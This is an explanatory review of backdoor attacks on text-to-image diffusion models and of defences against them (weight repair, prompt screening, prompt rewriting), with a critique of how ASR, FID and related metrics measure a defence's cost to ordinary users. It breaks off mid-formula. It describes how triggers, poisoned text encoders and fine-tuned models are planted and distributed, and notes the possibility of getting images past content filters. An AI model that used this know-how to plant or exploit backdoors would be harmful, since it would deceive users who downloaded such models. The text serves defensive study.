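# Robustness and output quality in defences against backdoored generative models

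## Backdoors in generative models and the two aims of a defence

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new content, such as a picture or a passage of text, from an input. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in such a model. When the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, the model produces an output the attacker chose in advance, called the backdoor target. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a single odd character or a pattern of noise. The model behaves normally on benign inputs, which contain no trigger.

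Several defences can stop backdoor attacks, but many of them make the model worse for ordinary users by lowering the quality of their pictures or refusing their requests. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from text-to-image diffusion models, which turn a written description (a prompt) into a picture.

### How a text-to-image diffusion model works

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. In training, developers take a real image x₀ and mix random noise ε into it over many steps, until nothing recognisable is left. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, give the usual formula for the image at step t:

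xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ᾱₜ is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows, so the image fades and the noise takes over. A neural network, the denoiser, receives the noisy image and the step number. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate of the noise and the noise actually added. To make a new image, the system starts from pure noise. At each step, the denoiser estimates the noise and the system removes some of it, until a clean image remains.

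An unconditional diffusion model does only this, and produces a random picture like those in its training data, such as a face. Following a prompt requires more components. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023) lists three core parts of Stable Diffusion, the openly released model that researchers have used for most backdoor experiments. A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into lists of numbers, the text embedding. An image autoencoder compresses pictures into a smaller "latent" form and expands them again, so that denoising takes less computation. The denoiser works on this latent form and takes the text embedding as an extra input at every step.

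The prompt influences the image through cross-attention. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced a design in which each location in the half-finished image supplies a query vector, and each token of the prompt supplies a key vector and a value vector. The better a location's query matches a token's key, the more that token's value contributes to that location. The review *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes the resulting weights as a soft alignment between text and image that determines which parts of the text influence which regions. In a picture of boats on a lake, the spot where a hull is forming should draw mostly on the word "boats".

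Stable Diffusion also amplifies the effect of the prompt. At each step, the denoiser estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the system scales up the difference between the two estimates. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) describes this procedure in full. The scaling increases the influence of everything the text embedding carries, wanted or not, on the result.

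The denoiser in Stable Diffusion v1.5 is a U-Net, an older type of image network. Newer generators often use a transformer instead, and few defences have been tested on those. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) are among those who tested their defence on both, in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*.

### A harmless example

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, altered only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion. Their system draws boats on a lake when a user asks for boats on a lake. But if the prompt has a Cyrillic "о" in place of one Latin "o", the system draws the singer Rick Astley. The two letters look the same but have different character codes, so the text encoder treats them as different inputs.

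The Cyrillic letter is the trigger, the picture of Astley is the backdoor target, and the same prompt written entirely in Latin letters is a benign input. An attacker could instead choose a violent or pornographic target. Zhai and colleagues also raise the possibility of using the trigger to get such pictures past a content filter.

### What attacks alter

Attacks differ in which part of the model they change and in how they alter the image. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, sorts the targets into five types. The triggered model may produce one fixed image whatever the prompt, stamp a patch onto an otherwise normal image, add an object, replace one object with another, or impose a style such as black and white. A defender can notice a fixed image much more easily than a cat in place of a dog.

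Some attacks change only the text encoder. One is Rickrolling, whose trigger either replaces the whole prompt with a hidden one or adds a single attribute to it, depending on the version. Another uses Textual Inversion, a popular method for teaching a model a new term from a few images. Huang and colleagues turned it into a backdoor by pairing the term with the wrong images, so that "beautiful car" produced a particular Chow Chow dog. They did the same with DreamBooth, an alternative method that changes the denoiser instead, but the trigger worked only some of the time.

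Other attacks leave the text encoder untouched and change the denoiser. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) makes a phrase in the prompt produce one fixed image. EvilEdit changes only the weights of the cross-attention layers and swaps one object for another. *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "beautiful cat" produces a zebra. BadT2I, by Zhai and colleagues, can insert a patch, exchange an object or change the style. In one of their examples, a dog sitting in an overturned umbrella becomes a cat, while the rest of the scene stays as the user requested.

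Both Zhai and colleagues and Huang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that attacking the text encoder alone gives only limited control over the image. The later benchmark by Lin and colleagues complicates this claim. In a test that tried to turn dogs into cats, with GPT-4o judging the results, Rickrolling, which attacks the text encoder, succeeded on 96.8% of triggered prompts, while BadT2I, which attacks the denoiser, succeeded on 40.3%. However, Rickrolling preserved only 5.5% of the other content in the prompt, against 82.2% for BadT2I, so BadT2I looks harder to spot. Rickrolling's low figure is expected, because the version tested discards the user's prompt by design.

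Unconditional models have no prompt, so their triggers sit in the starting noise. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) introduced the BadDiffusion attack, in which a model trained on celebrity faces generates new faces from plain noise but generates the same picture of a cat every time the noise contains a faint pattern of eyeglasses. According to the survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024), TrojDiff, an attack from about the same time, blends a whole image into the noise, whereas BadDiffusion uses a small pattern. *TrojDiff* (2023) also extended the idea to more diverse targets, including a whole category of images.

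### How a backdoored model reaches its users

Few people can afford to train a large diffusion model, so most start from one that somebody else has trained. VillanDiffusion, by Chou and colleagues, assumes that an attacker uploads a model to a public hub such as Hugging Face and a user downloads it. The user measures the quality of the model's ordinary output and accepts the model only if the scores are as good as a clean model's. The attacker has built the model to pass this test. Their earlier paper, BadDiffusion, gives the attacker two goals, "high utility", meaning that benign output is as good as a clean model's, and "high specificity", meaning that the trigger reliably produces the target.

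The attacker does not need to train a model from scratch either. People routinely fine-tune a public model (train it a little further on their own data) and publish the result. Chou and colleagues cite Waifu Diffusion, which was fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion, as an everyday example, and argue that an attacker could do the same. According to Zhai and colleagues, a customer who pays an outside firm or cloud platform to train a model runs a similar risk. Replacing one component may even be enough. Struppek and colleagues imagine a poisoned text encoder on a website whose address closely resembles the genuine one. They add that most applications use a downloaded encoder without further training that might disturb the backdoor.

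Wang and colleagues describe a longer chain, in which a company unknowingly downloads the compromised model, fine-tunes it on private data and sells access to it as an online service, so the people who type the prompts never have the model file.

Users can also set off a backdoor without meaning to. Struppek and colleagues suggest that a malicious prompt-improvement tool could insert a trigger into a user's text. A trigger can also be an ordinary phrase that people type for innocent reasons. Chew and colleagues describe a model that inserts the McDonald's logo whenever a prompt contains "delicious burger". A user who types that phrase just wants a picture of a burger, so a defence that refuses the request stops the attack but doesn't help the user.

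### What a defender can see

A defender's options depend on how much of the model they can see. A white-box defender, such as anyone who has downloaded the model, has the weights and can watch the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes while generating an image. *T2IShield* (2024) needs this access because it detects triggered prompts from their cross-attention maps, which become unusually alike across the words of the prompt. The method of Li and colleagues uses more of the model's internal values. It uses benign prompts to learn how the attention, the latent image and the predicted noise normally change from one step to the next, and flags a prompt when the changes depart from that pattern.

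A grey-box defender sees some intermediate signals but not the weights. The defender Wang and colleagues have in mind is an outside auditor, such as a government agency or a platform that resells access to many models. A service provider will usually refuse to give the auditor its weights, since they are trade secrets. It might agree by contract to share a log of the noise predictions, which the model computes anyway, and a few hundred clean examples for comparison. The log can help reveal a trigger, which tends to make the predictions at neighbouring steps differ more than usual at certain stages of the process. The arrangement depends on providers signing such contracts, and whether they would is an open question.

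*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines a black-box defender as one who sees only user queries and generated results, and has no knowledge of the model's weights or architecture. Anyone who uses a model through a paid online interface is in this position. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same restriction but assumes the defender knows which general types of attack exist, though not which one, if any, is present. This assumption is fairly mild for known attacks but harder to justify for attacks nobody has published yet.

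A black-box defender cannot inspect or change the model itself, but can send extra prompts, compare the resulting pictures, change a prompt before it goes in and withhold a picture after it comes out.

### Repairing, screening and rewriting

Weight repair changes the model's parameters to remove the backdoor, so it needs white-box access at the point of repair. T2IShield edits the model so that the suspected trigger has no meaning, while Wang and colleagues have the service provider fine-tune the model at the steps where the auditor saw something odd. If the repair works, it removes the backdoor permanently and nobody has to check prompts any more. The drawback is that the altered weights are used to generate every later picture for every user. The risk of damage is greatest when an attack has redirected an everyday word. Wang and colleagues warn that if a backdoor turns "dog" into "zebra",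 a repair that blindly erases the link may also erase the model's ability to draw a dog.

Prompt screening filters prompts before they reach the model and leaves the model itself unchanged. Guan and colleagues compare it to a firewall, which rejects suspicious inputs and lets the rest through. Their own filter appends unrelated phrases to the prompt, generates a batch of pictures and treats the prompt as triggered if the pictures remain too similar. Users whose prompts pass get the same picture they would have got without the filter, perhaps after a delay, but users whose harmless prompts look suspicious get no picture.

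The number of users wrongly flagged depends on where the defender sets the threshold. The white-box detector from Li and colleagues that tracks changes between steps sets it at the average score of benign prompts plus a chosen multiple of their standard deviation. If benign scores follow the bell curve that the method fits to them, a multiple of 2 would wrongly flag about 2.3% of benign prompts, and a multiple of 3 only about 0.1%. The higher threshold also lets more real attacks through. Even when screening correctly flags an attack, it doesn't recover the picture the user wanted, as the burger example shows. Chew and colleagues raise this objection to UFID. They were promoting a rival method, but the objection applies to any defence that only refuses.

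Prompt rewriting changes the text before the model receives it and aims to break the trigger while keeping the meaning. It needs no access to the model's internals. PEPPER, one such method, uses a language model to replace phrases with others that differ in meaning but would look similar in a picture, such as "beige beverage" for "latte coffee". The language model then adds a few unobtrusive details. The backdoor stays in the model, but the rewritten prompt should no longer activate it.

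The defender does not know in advance which prompts contain a trigger, so the defence rewrites every prompt unless a detector runs first. Most users would then receive a slightly different picture from the one they asked for. If "latte" becomes "beige beverage", for example, the image may show another drink. Cruder rewriting does more damage. Chew and colleagues note that changing a single letter can turn "cat" into "car" and "pen" into "pan". *Trigger without Trace* (2025), which proposes a stealthier attack, reports that an earlier rewriting method from the same group was very good at stopping triggers but greatly degraded the images from benign prompts.

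### The two aims

A defence should achieve a low attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered inputs whose output shows the backdoor target. It should also preserve the image quality of outputs for benign inputs and how well they match the prompt. Either aim is trivial to meet alone, since refusing every prompt gives an ASR of zero and using no defence leaves benign outputs unchanged. A low ASR alone is therefore weak evidence that the defended model is useful.

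Judging a defence on either aim requires a no-defence baseline, meaning the backdoored model's ASR and quality scores before the defence is applied. An ASR of 5% after a defence is a large improvement on the 96.8% that Lin and colleagues recorded for Rickrolling, but it would be almost no improvement for an attack that originally worked 6% of the time. Baseline quality tends to be high because the attacker has already tried to keep benign output good, so a defence can do little to improve output for ordinary users and could make it much worse.

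Why do the two aims conflict, if a defence could in principle remove only the backdoor? How should we measure the loss, given that a worse picture, a refused prompt and an altered request are different kinds of harm? Can a defender who sees only prompts and pictures, and so cannot repair the model, still reduce that loss?

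## How the loss of quality is measured

For a defence, researchers usually report the attack success rate (ASR) to measure security and the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to measure image quality. Both depend heavily on the details of the test. FID also does not measure whether each picture matches its prompt, which users care about, so some papers add other measures.

### Attack success rate and its judges

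The hard part of calculating an ASR is deciding whether an image shows the backdoor target. A test can involve thousands of images, so researchers mostly use software for this.

When an attack produces one fixed picture, measurement is simple, and Lin and colleagues use the average squared difference between each output and that picture. Other targets require a model that recognises content. Zhai and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the three kinds of target in BadT2I, which Lin and colleagues criticise as slow and inflexible because every new target needs another classifier. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026), a paper on attacks against generators with several text encoders, also varies the model by target, using a specially trained classifier for styles and a question-answering model for added attributes.

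Ready-made models avoid the extra training. One is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. It turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, and the more alike the lists are, the better the match. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2024) counts an attack as successful if CLIP assigns the image to the target's class. Lin and colleagues used two other models to judge the same attacks. One was a vision transformer (ViT), an image classifier with a fixed list of labels, so they first had to collect every label that counts as a cat. The other was GPT-4o, which they gave the image and a yes-or-no question, such as whether it contains a cat.

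The choice of judge can change the result a lot. Lin and colleagues found that EvilEdit succeeded on 37.1% of triggered prompts according to the ViT and 61.1% according to GPT-4o. They attributed the gap to the ViT giving each image only one label, so a cat on a sofa might count as a sofa. In the PEPPER paper, Chew and colleagues found that one undefended Textual Inversion backdoor had an ASR of 21% by CLIP and 42% by GPT-4o. The gap was far wider when they tested the UFID filter against an EvilEdit backdoor with short prompts. The filter looks useless by CLIP, with an ASR of 99%, but quite good by GPT-4o, with an ASR of 11%.

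Chew and colleagues checked their automated judges against human annotators. They used 200 images generated from long prompts with PEPPER in place, covering all the attacks in their test. Three annotators independently decided whether each image contained the backdoor target, and the researchers treated the majority vote as the correct answer. CLIP's labels matched the vote on 99.0% of the images and GPT-4o's on 98.5%.

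This is good evidence that both judges can detect a target in images of this kind, but the test was fairly easy. PEPPER blocks most of the attacks, so most of the images had no target. Averaged over the paper's nine triggers, the ASR with PEPPER was about 12% by CLIP and 10% by GPT-4o. If the sample covered the triggers evenly, a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the annotators about 90% of the time. The sample also left out the short-prompt UFID images, on which the two judges disagreed sharply. The annotators did not rate image quality or how well the images matched the prompts, so the check supports the paper's ASR figures but not its quality figures.

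The prompts matter as well as the judge. Chew and colleagues tested two EvilEdit triggers without any defence. Both worked every time in short prompts such as "a photo of" followed by the trigger, but at most 5% of the time in longer captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. A defence tested only on the longer captions would therefore have had almost no attacks to stop.

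Struppek and colleagues doubted in 2022 that a success rate suits image generators, because the effect of a trigger is more qualitative than a wrong label. Some of their triggered images, for example, still contained parts of the original prompt. They instead reported the average CLIP similarity between triggered images and the attacker's hidden prompt, which gives credit for partial success. For comparison, a clean model that received the hidden prompts directly scored about 0.30. Most later papers still report a success rate, which is easier to read.

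### Fréchet inception distance

FID compares two sets of images, usually one set from the generator and one of real photographs. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, describe the procedure. Each image goes through Inception-V3, a network trained to classify the photographs in a large collection called ImageNet. Researchers ignore the network's final answer and keep the 2,048 numbers, or features, from the layer just before it. They then summarise each set of images by the mean of its features, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The distance between the two summaries is:

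FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The formula treats both sets of features as bell curves in many dimensions.

Suppose the network gave only one number per image. The real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated images have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The means contribute (0 − 1)² = 1, and the variances, 1 and 4, contribute 1 + 4 − 2√(1 × 4) = 1. The FID is therefore 2, while two sets with the same mean and spread would score 0. Half of the distance comes from the generated images' shifted mean and half from their larger spread, but the FID does not separate the two. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues make the same criticism of FID scores used in practice.

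The FID formula does not use the prompts. If someone shuffled 10,000 generated pictures among their prompts, so that a request for a dog returned a bus, the FID would not change. A defence could therefore give many users the wrong picture and still have a good FID, as long as the overall mix of pictures looked right.

The features also reflect the task Inception-V3 was trained on, which was classifying ImageNet images. ImageNet has no category for faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mapped which parts of generated portraits most influenced FID, and these were mostly outside the face, where the network detected things like seat belts and bow ties. They then selected generated portraits so that the mix of ImageNet classes matched that of the real photographs. The FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70, although the generator had not changed and its pictures were no better. With CLIP features, the same selection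 lowered the distance by only 0.7%. A change of about 10% in FID therefore need not mean any visible change in quality.

Sample size also affects the FID. The covariance of 2,048 features contains about 2.1 million distinct values, which cannot be estimated accurately from a few thousand images, and the errors raise the score. In *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018), a comparison that should have given an FID near zero still gave about 8.1 with 10,000 images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used 50,000 images and describe this as standard practice, but backdoor researchers often use far fewer. Struppek and colleagues used 10,000 prompts, and *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) used 5,000.

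Using the same number of images for every model helps, but does not fully solve the problem, because the size of the error also depends on the model. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) showed this, including a case in which two generators with the same architecture swapped places in the ranking as the number of images changed. The paper proposes calculating FID at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite number of images. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) notes that the earlier paper did not prove how many images this requires. The error may also differ between a backdoored model and its repaired version, so a small difference between their scores may come from the estimate itself.

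According to the review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), common programs shrink images in different ways before passing them to Inception-V3, and this difference alone can produce very different scores. Struppek and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both used clean-fid, a standard library designed to prevent this problem.

### One attack with four different scores

Several groups have measured the FID of a Rickrolling model with no defence, and their results differ widely. The table also includes the clean model that Struppek and colleagues started from.

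| Test | FID | Benign prompts | Images generated | Comparison images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues, clean model | 17.05 | MS-COCO captions | 10,000 | 40,504 MS-COCO photographs |
| Lin and colleagues | 19.25 | MS-COCO captions | 10,000 | MS-COCO (implied) |
| Chew and colleagues, 2024 | 41.36 | Captions of celebrity faces | 3,000 | Real images, presumably of the same faces |
| Chew and colleagues, PEPPER, short prompts | 12.71 | "A photo of" templates | Not stated | Not stated |
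| Chew and colleagues, PEPPER, long prompts | 23.38 | MS-COCO captions | Not stated | Not stated |

The version of the attack probably explains little of this. Lin and colleagues and the 2024 paper both used the version that replaces the whole prompt, and the PEPPER paper used the same two trigger characters as the 2024 paper. Lin and colleagues also tested the version that only adds a style, and its FID was 19.05, almost the same as when the whole prompt is replaced.

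The prompts and comparison images probably explain much more. In the 2024 test, Chew and colleagues used MS-COCO for the Rickrolling attack but celebrity faces for the FID. A general-purpose generator may frame and light faces differently from a particular portrait collection, so even a clean model might do badly on this test. The paper gives no score for a clean model, so the score of 41.36 doesn't show how much harm the attack did. In the PEPPER paper, the score for the same attack nearly doubles when the prompts change from short templates to MS-COCO captions.

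Comparing scores across papers can reverse a conclusion, so only changes within a single test are worth comparing. With PEPPER in place, the long-prompt FID for Rickrolling is 31.76. This is worse than the 23.38 without a defence in the same test, but it would look like a clear improvement next to the 41.36 reported in 2024.

Some of those changes are also hard to interpret. In the 2024 test, the FID fell from 41.36 to 31.25 when the defence altered the wording and spelling of harmless prompts. A lower FID could mean that the pictures improved, but it seems more likely that the altered prompts happened to produce a mix of pictures closer to the comparison set. FID alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

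Wang and colleagues compute the FID between pictures from the tested model and pictures from a clean reference model, rather than photographs. This arguably suits the purpose better, because even a clean model's pictures differ from photographs, and the defence doesn't cause that difference. But it puts the scores on yet another scale. Their undefended EvilEdit model scores 36.28 on benign prompts, against 17.67 for EvilEdit in the benchmark by Lin and colleagues. Wang and colleagues describe an evaluation set with only 500 benign prompts per attack. If they computed the FID from those, the sample size could account for a good part of the higher figure.

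### Measures that compare a picture with its prompt or its clean version

The CLIP score is the most common way to test whether pictures match their prompts. It is the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the text, averaged over many pairs. Lin and colleagues calculate it on 1,000 MS-COCO prompts. Shuffling the pictures among the prompts would sharply lower the CLIP score but leave the FID unchanged.

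The CLIP score barely responds to small but important changes. Li and colleagues showed this in the BlackMirror paper when they tried to detect backdoors from the score alone. A VillanDiffusion backdoor that replaced the whole picture lowered the score from 0.2920 to 0.1979, a drop of about a third. A backdoor that turned a dog into a cat lowered it only from 0.3206 to 0.3046, or 5%, and one that removed all colour lowered it to 0.3190. Presumably the average score would also hardly change if a defence that repairs the model or rewrites prompts turned dogs into cats in some users' images.

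Averages can also hide damage to one group of prompts. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) compared a clean model with a Rickrolling model whose target was a black-and-white style, using prompts without the trigger. CLIP scores dropped on prompts related to black-and-white pictures, compared with control prompts on other subjects. Textual Inversion, which changes only the embedding of one term, caused little such damage. A random sample of captions would contain few prompts about black-and-white pictures, so its average score could look fine. The drop also means that a backdoored model may be worse than a clean one on prompts related to the attacker's target before anyone applies a defence.

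LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, measures how different two images would look to a person, with zero meaning that they are identical. Lin and colleagues use it to compare the images that a clean model and a backdoored one produce from the same benign prompt and starting noise. In their tests, the EvilEdit and Textual Inversion backdoors had similar FID scores, 17.67 and 18.44, but very different LPIPS scores, 0.1783 and 0.0055. The Textual Inversion model produced almost the same images as the clean model, while EvilEdit changed individual images more but kept their overall quality about the same.

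LPIPS can penalise a picture for being different even when it is no worse. If the clean model draws a brown dog facing left and the other model draws an equally good one facing right, the difference counts against the second model. This is a particular problem for prompt rewriting, which almost always changes the picture's layout. LPIPS also needs a clean version of the model, which a defender may not have.

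Lin and colleagues added two measures that use GPT-4o to check an image against its prompt. The first, accuracy (ACC), applies to benign prompts. GPT-4o lists the objects and details in the prompt, turns each into a yes-or-no question and answers the questions from the image. For a prompt requesting three black dogs running on a beach, the questions are whether the image contains a dog, three dogs, three black dogs and a beach. If the image shows three brown dogs in a field, two of the four answers are "yes", so the ACC is 50%.

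The second measure, the preservation success rate (PSR), applies to triggered prompts and leaves out whatever the attacker meant to change. If the backdoor turns dogs into cats, the only question left for the beach prompt is whether the image shows a beach. A high PSR means the attack is precise and therefore hard to notice, so Lin and colleagues count it in the attacker's favour. PSR is less useful for judging a defence, because it excludes the object the user lost. A defence that restored the beach but not the dogs would get a perfect score on this prompt. Asking the full set of ACC questions about triggered prompts would test recovery better.

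These measures can detect a missing object or a wrong number of dogs, which FID doesn't reflect and the CLIP score reflects only slightly. However, ACC is a poor measure of visual quality, because a blurred or badly drawn beach still counts as a beach. GPT-4o also performs every step in a single run, from listing the objects to calculating the percentage, so a mistake at any step affects the result. The human check in the PEPPER paper covered only whether GPT-4o could recognise a backdoor target, not whether it answers these more detailed questions correctly.

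ACC also depends on which model judges the images. For Rickrolling, benign ACC was 83.41% with GPT-4o but 52.4% with the ViT, which gives each image a single label and checks only whether that label matches the requested object.

### Benign quality, recovery and refusal

A defence can affect users in three ways, which papers often combine under words like "quality" or "utility". It can change the pictures produced from benign prompts. When a prompt contains a trigger, the defence may or may not recover the picture the user wanted. It can also refuse to produce any picture.

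Wang and colleagues measure quality separately for benign and triggered prompts, using two FID scores. FID_c uses benign prompts and FID_t uses triggered ones, and both compare the model's pictures with those of the clean reference model. Both scores are useful because a defence can stop an attack without giving the user the right picture. An editing method called UCE, for instance, removes a backdoor by giving the trigger phrase the meaning of an empty text. Against EvilEdit, it would look almost perfect if judged only by the ASR, which fell from 46.8% to 0.6%. But FID_t improved only from 134.46 to 116.13, because the model stopped producing the attacker's zebra but still did not produce the requested dog. Benign pictures also became much worse, with FID_c rising from 36.28 to 112.40.

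FID_t has the usual weakness of comparing sets of images rather than individual ones. It also depends on how much of each image an attack changes. One version of BadT2I added its patch to every triggered image, yet its FID_t before any repair was 54.41, far below EvilEdit's. Someone who looked only at FID_t might conclude that the patch attack had mostly failed.

The choice of benign prompts can also hide damage. Wang and colleagues describe an evaluation set for EvilEdit, whose trigger is "beautiful dog", in which the benign prompts contain no dogs. They warn that a repair could ruin the model's ability to draw an ordinary dog, but such damage might barely affect a score from those prompts. A better test would include many harmless prompts close to the trigger, such as "a sleeping dog" or "a beautiful horse".

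Refusal needs a different measure, because a detector doesn't alter the pictures it lets through. Chew and colleagues conclude that UFID "cannot be sensibly evaluated using FID". Calculating the FID of only the pictures that get through would leave out the users who got nothing. A detector that refused half of all harmless prompts at random would have the same FID as one that refused none, apart from the effect of the smaller sample.

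The right measure for this harm is the false positive rate, the share of benign prompts that the detector wrongly flags. A detector that flags 5 of 100 benign prompts has a false positive rate of 5%, which some papers report as a true negative rate of 95%. Wang and colleagues report accuracy and AUROC, neither of which gives the false positive rate. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen benign one. It summarises performance across all possible thresholds, not at the single threshold a working system has to use.

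Accuracy is the share of all prompts that the detector classifies correctly. In a test with 500 benign and 500 triggered prompts, a detector with 90% accuracy makes 100 mistakes. It might miss 100 attacks and refuse no harmless prompts, or catch every attack and refuse 100 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 20%. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these two detectors, which would be very different to use. Triggered prompts are also presumably much rarer in ordinary use than in an evenly split test, which makes false alarms more important.

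### What a common scale would need

To compare a repair, a detector and a rewriting method directly, researchers would need to run all three on the same backdoored models with the same prompts and the same judge. They would also need to state what share of the prompts contain triggers and include refused prompts in the average.

ACC could be a starting point, with refused prompts scored as zero because the user gets none of the requested content. Suppose a backdoored model has an ACC of 84% on benign prompts, and a repair lowers it to 80%. A detector with a false positive rate of 5% would leave ACC at 84% on the other 95% of prompts, for an overall average of 79.8%. The two defences would therefore reduce quality for ordinary users by about the same amount, whereas the usual measures would report a quality score for the repair and a false positive rate for the detector. On triggered prompts,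 a defence that recovers the intended picture would score above zero, while one that only refuses would score zero.

The numbers would still depend on a judgement about which harms are worse. A person whose prompt is refused knows it and can reword the prompt. Someone who asks for a latte and gets a slightly different drink may not mind, or may not notice until the picture has been printed. Scoring a refusal as zero is simple but may be too harsh for a casual user who can easily retry, and too lenient for a business that would lose customers.

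## Analyses of why suppressing a backdoor harms normal output

An ideal defence would remove the backdoor and change nothing else. The defender would need to know where the backdoor is to do that, but the way attackers train their models tends to hide its location.

### The attack objective

Lin and colleagues write the main attacks on diffusion models as versions of a single training objective. The attacker adjusts the model to make this sum as small as possible:

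L = α · L_text + β · L_noise + γ · L_utility

The first two terms plant the backdoor. L_text is the squared difference between the picture the model draws from a triggered prompt and the picture the attacker wants. L_noise is the equivalent for triggers in the starting noise. L_utility is the squared difference between the backdoored model's picture and the clean model's picture, given the same benign prompt and noise. The terms' weights are α, β and γ. Rickrolling gives the text term a weight of 0.1 and the utility term a weight of 1. BadT2I and EvilEdit weight the two equally.

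If the attacker gets the utility term close to zero, the two models generate almost the same picture from any benign prompt like those in the attacker's training data. A defender could then generate thousands of benign pictures and learn very little about which weights contain the backdoor. Fine-tuning on benign pictures may not help much either, because the model already does well on them and the training changes its weights only slightly.

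It seems to follow that a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to intervene broadly, by changing many weights or by screening or rewriting every prompt, which also affects benign prompts. Lin and colleagues did not test this inference from the formula, and it has exceptions. Triggered prompts can leave traces inside the model, such as the unusual cross-attention maps that T2IShield looks for. A defender who identifies the trigger from these traces can target it directly.

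### Triggers made of ordinary words

Even a defender who knows the trigger may be unable to remove it without harming normal output. Editing methods such as UCE give the trigger the meaning of an empty string. If the trigger "beautiful dog" makes the model generate a zebra, this edit removes the zebra but also the dog, so a user who asks for "a beautiful dog asleep on a sofa" might get only the sofa.

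Struppek and colleagues used the same operation on purpose. They planted backdoors that mapped words associated with nudity to an empty string, which erased those concepts from the model. This is a safety feature when nobody should be able to request the concept, but it is damage when users need it. Trials of concept-erasing edits show how large that damage can be.

How much suppressing a backdoor harms normal output depends on what the trigger means to users. Li and colleagues' BlackMirror paper gives the example of "a phôto of a dog", where the trigger is the accented letter. An English-speaking user loses nothing when the accent is removed. A Cyrillic "о" is also harmless to remove from English text, though it is an ordinary letter in Russian. The paper's test prompts for EvilEdit are much harder to repair, because the trigger "beautiful cat" is usually the subject of the sentence. One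 prompt describes a small beautiful cat resting beside a sleeping cat. Erasing only the trigger would remove one of the two animals, and an edit that also affected the word "cat" would remove both.

A better edit would restore the original meaning of "beautiful dog". To do this, the defender would need to know how a clean model represents the phrase, but may not have a clean model. The defender could instead use the representation of a similar phrase, such as "pretty dog", but only if the attack has not affected that phrase too.

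### Whether similar phrases escape

A text encoder gives similar embeddings to phrases with similar meanings, such as "beautiful car" and "beautiful automobile". Chew and colleagues have published two different accounts of how an attack affects these embeddings.

Chew and colleagues (2024) plotted embeddings before and after a Textual Inversion attack that tied "beautiful car" to a Chow Chow dog. The attack moved the trigger from near its variants to next to "chow chow", while the variants stayed behind. The researchers concluded that near neighbours can escape the backdoor. Swapping the trigger for a close synonym or a misspelling should therefore restore the right picture, and the model drew a car when given "beautful car".

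A year later, Chew and colleagues reported in the PEPPER paper that attacks also affect phrases similar in meaning to the trigger. For example, an EvilEdit model that turns "beautiful cat" into a zebra also draws a zebra for "pretty neko" (*neko* is Japanese for cat). Another EvilEdit backdoor still worked almost every time after simple paraphrasing.

Differences between the attacks probably explain much of the disagreement. Textual Inversion changes the embedding of only one term. EvilEdit changes the cross-attention weights, which the model applies to every token. If the new weights make one embedding produce a zebra, they will probably do something similar to nearby embeddings. The 2024 paper did not test EvilEdit, but its small text changes worked less well against VillanDiffusion, which also changes the denoiser, than against the other two attacks. The PEPPER paper describes attacks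 on the denoiser as often capturing a wider range of phrases.

The evidence for the neighbourhood effect is still thin. "Pretty neko" is a single example. The paraphrasing test used the trigger "mb pen", and because "mb" is not an ordinary word, a synonym tool may have left it unchanged. If "mb" survived in most of the rewritten prompts, the test shows that paraphrasing often fails to remove a trigger, not that neighbouring phrases are affected. A more convincing test would measure the attack success rate (ASR) for many phrases at increasing distances from the trigger.

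If the effect is real, prompt rewriting faces a dilemma, because a close paraphrase may remain inside the affected region and a distant one may no longer describe what the user wanted. PEPPER tries to avoid this by using visually similar phrases, but they can work only as well as they match the original visually. In one of its examples, a "high stone tower with windows" becomes a "tall granite pillar with arched glass openings", which describes a similar but different building.

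Weight repair would face a similar problem. An edit that corrected only "beautiful cat" might leave "pretty neko" still producing zebras, and an edit broad enough to cover every affected phrase would change the meaning of a larger number of harmless phrases.

### Diluting the trigger with a longer prompt

PEPPER also makes prompts longer, and Chew and colleagues offer a mathematical intuition for why this should weaken a trigger. Cross-attention computes a matrix of weights:

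A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

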